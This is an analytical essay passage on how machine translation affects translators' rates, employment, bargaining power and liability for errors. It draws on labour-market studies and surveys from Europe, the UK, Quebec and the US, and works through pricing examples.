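Payment by the word also leaves the translator with the risk of a bad draft. In the example, the translator earns €60 an hour at the discounted rate if the draft saves 60% of the time, and €27 if it saves 10%. Under hourly pay, the client would pay for the extra time. Most freelancers in both countries thought hourly rates were the best way to price post-editing, but Belgian agencies mostly paid by the word. The agencies often paid even less for sentences similar to ones in a database of earlier translations.

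Who runs the software affects how much the translator earns. If the translator in the example uses it privately, saves 30% of the time and still charges €0.10 a word, hourly income rises to €57. If the agency runs it and pays €0.06 a word, the same time saving leaves the translator with €34 an hour. In the first case the translator keeps the gain, as a law firm does under a fixed fee.

In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), 69% of freelancers said they used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58% a year earlier. Clients, mostly agencies, had machine-translated 24% of freelancers' projects before sending them, the same share as the year before.

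### Google Translate and translators' jobs

The best-known study of how machine translation affected employment, *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), compares 695 local labour markets in the US after 2010, when Google released its Translate app. If the software displaces translators, their employment should have grown less where people used it more.

Each one-percentage-point rise in the use of Google Translate was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator jobs. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more of these jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. This doesn't mean that 28,000 translators were dismissed.

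A simple comparison of places can mislead, because an area with a weak economy might have both fewer translators and more people looking for free software. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the software but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both methods supported the result.

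They also studied millions of job advertisements and found that employers in areas with heavy use of machine translation advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. The effect was weaker in IT and engineering. The loss extends beyond translators to receptionists, sales staff and others who earned more because they spoke a second language.

The study measures what clients do only roughly, through local interest in Google Translate, and most of the period it covers came before language models were good translators. Translation work also crosses local boundaries easily. If a company in Chicago stops hiring a freelancer in rural Ohio, the lost work appears in Ohio, where few people may use the software. Comparing places would then understate the national loss.

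Frey notes that the US translation industry still grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. That is about a 10% rise, but consumer prices rose about 18%, so real revenue fell slightly. The number of words translated could still have risen if the price per word fell.

### What translators report

Surveys provide more recent evidence, though they mostly reach members of professional associations. The European survey is open to anyone in the industry, but associations help run it. Girletti and Lefer recruited through the two national associations and social media. *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) covers members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), who answered in summer 2024. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional body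 in late 2025.

| Place | Who answered | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 654 freelancers and 179 companies | 27% of companies' revenue, up from 20% |
| Belgium and Switzerland | 176 and 194 freelancers | About half offer it |
| UK | 381 ITI members | 23.5% of their work on average |
| Quebec | 175 completed the survey | Most see their work shifting towards it |

These samples could be biased in either direction. Members of associations tend to charge more, so average rates may be lower than the surveys suggest. Worried translators may be more likely to answer, which would make the mood look worse than it is. But the surveys leave out people who have already left the profession, and they include few beginners. Almost half of the Quebec respondents had more than twenty years of experience.

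In the European results for 2024, half of the translation companies reported that revenue fell, by 19% on average, while 18% reported growth, by 16% on average. Only 57% of freelancers said they earned enough from freelancing, and 23% were considering giving it up. In Quebec, 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. According to Lara Translate, which sells translation software, the European survey for 2026 found that 41% of freelance translators saw a financially sustainable future, down from 64% three years earlier.

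Another survey from 2024, which Girletti and Lefer cite, had much more positive results. About 70% of its 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and only 35.5% had less work. But even if every rate stays the same, a translator's average pay per word can fall as more of the work becomes lower-paid post-editing. At €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, moving from 20% post-editing to 50% lowers the average by 13%.

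### Has the amount of work fallen?

Luis Garicano told Mounk in the interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that everybody had expected AI to decimate translators, but labour statistics showed no drop in the amount of translation work. He took this as a sign that AI so far assists workers more than it replaces them.

This is compatible with Frey and Llanos-Paredes's result, because growth that never happened doesn't appear in the statistics as a fall. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) also found that job postings for language professionals had not declined. The European companies provide some support too, since human translation rose from 32% to 37% of their revenue in 2024, even as post-editing grew. But many companies lost revenue that year, and the survey reached a different mix of firms, so the larger share may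 not mean much more work.

The US figures now look worse than Garicano suggests. The Financial Times reports that the number of translators and interpreters has fallen markedly over the past five years, and that their share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak. Their pay began to fall relative to the average worker's around 2010, and their typical wages are now consistently below the average for the first time. In Canada, the government's Translation Bureau, a major employer, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

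Those US figures cover employees only, while most translators in the European survey, and just over half in Quebec, are independent. A count of people can also miss a loss of work among freelancers. If 100 freelancers each go from 30 hours of translation a week to 20, and translation is still their main job, the count stays at 100 even though they work a third fewer hours. A good test would need data on freelancers' hours and earnings over time, which employee statistics can't provide.

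Freelance platforms provide partial evidence. The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to an Oxford Internet Institute index cited by the Financial Times. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)* provides better evidence on cause because it uses Google's switch to neural translation, a more accurate method, as a natural experiment on one large platform. The number of translation jobs fell considerably in the languages the new system covered, with a larger drop in standardised work than in creative work.

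Platforms probably attract the clients who care most about price, so data from them may overstate what happened elsewhere. Some clients may also have started hiring their regular translators outside the platform. Even so, it is hard to explain all the evidence as a stable market in which translators have only become more productive. Clients may well be getting more words translated than ever, as Garicano's argument would predict, while paying translators for fewer hours.

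### Why translators struggle to hold their price

Agencies seem to have passed the price cuts on to translators. Suppose a client pays an agency €0.16 a word for translation and the agency pays the translator €0.10. For post-editing, the client pays 40% less, or €0.096, and the translator gets €0.06. The agency's margin stays at 38%, the client keeps the whole saving, and the translator has to take on more words or work faster.

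The real figures look similar. The companies in the European survey reported a stable average margin of 38% on translation, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in an article quoted by Chemjobber (2023), put the discount for machine drafts with human checking at about 40%. These figures come from different places and years, so they are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Most freelancers in the European survey said it was virtually impossible to negotiate payment terms or general conditions with large agencies. Like the self-employed truck drivers, they may break competition law if they agree on a minimum price. Girletti and Lefer note that the law discourages some national associations from even collecting data on rates.

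Translators can refuse this work, as 57% of respondents to a 2022 French survey did, but refusing works only if others refuse too. Translators told O'Connor that less skilled people are replacing experienced colleagues who leave, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. Someone who couldn't write a good Czech sentence from scratch may be able to tidy one up, and the client may not notice the errors they miss. Agencies can also hire abroad, and some Swiss translators complained about cheaper competitors in other countries.

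*Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) finds only a limited link between experience and income among people who translate for film and television. It also suggests they might gain from collective organisation, which is still weak in most of this market.

Freelance post-editors are in a stronger position in Switzerland, where they often work directly for clients, usually by the hour, at an average of about €99. Swiss agencies paid about €53, though only six people reported an agency rate. Working directly removes the agency's share and lets the translator explain to the client why a bad draft takes longer. In Belgium, where most post-editors work through agencies, 49% of freelancers were dissatisfied with their income, compared with 27% in Switzerland. Swiss wages are higher in general, so the client relationship explains only part of the gap.

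ITI (2026) reports that translators with unclear rates and little control over how post-editing is organised have lower wellbeing and are more likely to consider leaving. In the earlier UK survey, respondents who did more post-editing enjoyed it more but felt their pay was less fair. Some may have taken on more because they liked it.

Easier entry doesn't make it easier to become a good translator. Trainees used to learn on simple texts, which software now translates. Nearly half of the 48 Quebec respondents in a position to supervise students were less willing to do so than before, or no longer willing at all. A degree that leads to the title of certified translator must include a work placement, so fewer supervisors could mean fewer certified translators.

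### Court papers, medical leaflets and novels

Under Garicano's theory, ordinary commercial translation would be a weak bundle of tasks, because an agency can have a machine write the draft and anyone check it. The job is harder to split when a client needs a particular person's name on the translation.

In many countries, only a sworn translator can certify a document for use in court. US immigration authorities require translators to certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to make it, but they don't need a licence. These rules guarantee that someone signs, as in law and radiology, but competition among the people allowed to sign can still push the price down.

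The protection also covers only certified documents, not legal translation in general. A company that just needs to understand a foreign contract can use software instead. Legal work was among the weakest areas for freelancers in the European survey in 2024, although some respondents expected demand for sworn translation to grow. Quebec's certified translators have a similar problem, because the law reserves their title but clients can still buy translations from people without it.

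Lee found that medical and legal clients were willing to pay extra for human translation because errors could be so expensive. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule reserves this post-editing work for qualified translators, but it doesn't secure them the higher rate for translating from scratch.

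Literary translators rely on their status as authors rather than on certification. Copyright law treats a translation as a creative work in its own right, and readers and reviewers can judge the translator's voice. Publishers also have a practical reason to hire a person, since US law gives no copyright to text that a machine produced alone. Translating a novel is hard to split between a machine and a person because early choices affect dialogue many chapters later.

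This hasn't made literary translators well paid. In a Finnish study that Girletti and Lefer describe, they earned less than business and audiovisual translators, yet rated their own status highly whether or not they were satisfied with their income. Many people want to translate novels, and few novels sell enough to pay their translators well. Subtitling takes creativity too, but agencies could split it between machines and people because they control the work and viewers rarely know who wrote the subtitles.

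### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an agency sends a freelancer a machine translation of a 2,000-word medicine leaflet. The draft leaves out the "not" in "do not take with alcohol", and the freelancer misses the error. The manufacturer has to recall the leaflets, which costs €50,000.

The manufacturer would normally claim against the agency, because it hired the agency. The agency may then try to recover the money from the freelancer if the contract makes the freelancer responsible for the final text. Claiming against the software's supplier is harder, since its terms usually exclude this kind of loss. At €0.06 a word, the freelancer earned €120 for the leaflet and would need to post-edit more than 400 like it to cover the cost. Professional insurance may pay if the freelancer has it and the policy covers machine drafts.

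Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits freelance post-editors better than it fits the lawyers at Pinsent Masons, because the agency chooses the software and sets a price that limits how long the freelancer can spend on each sentence. One translator told O'Connor that post-editors have to work as fast as possible to maintain their hourly rate, and are "really stressed because you can't let any errors through". The case is different when a freelancer runs the software privately and charges the full rate, because that freelancer chose the tool and had time to check its output, much like a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief.

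Agencies could share the burden by checking the corrected text themselves, but many have little formal quality control. About 30% of the companies in the European survey had no certification, and interest in the international standard for post-editing had stalled. Only 16% of the companies used software to evaluate quality, compared with 62% of freelancers.

Comparing the machine's draft with the delivered text would show whether the freelancer introduced the mistake or failed to catch it, but not whether the price allowed enough time to find it. O'Connor also hears that more companies are dropping post-editors because they are satisfied with the raw machine translation. Without a post-editor, the manufacturer would have no freelancer to blame for the missing "not", and patients would lose the last person likely to notice it.
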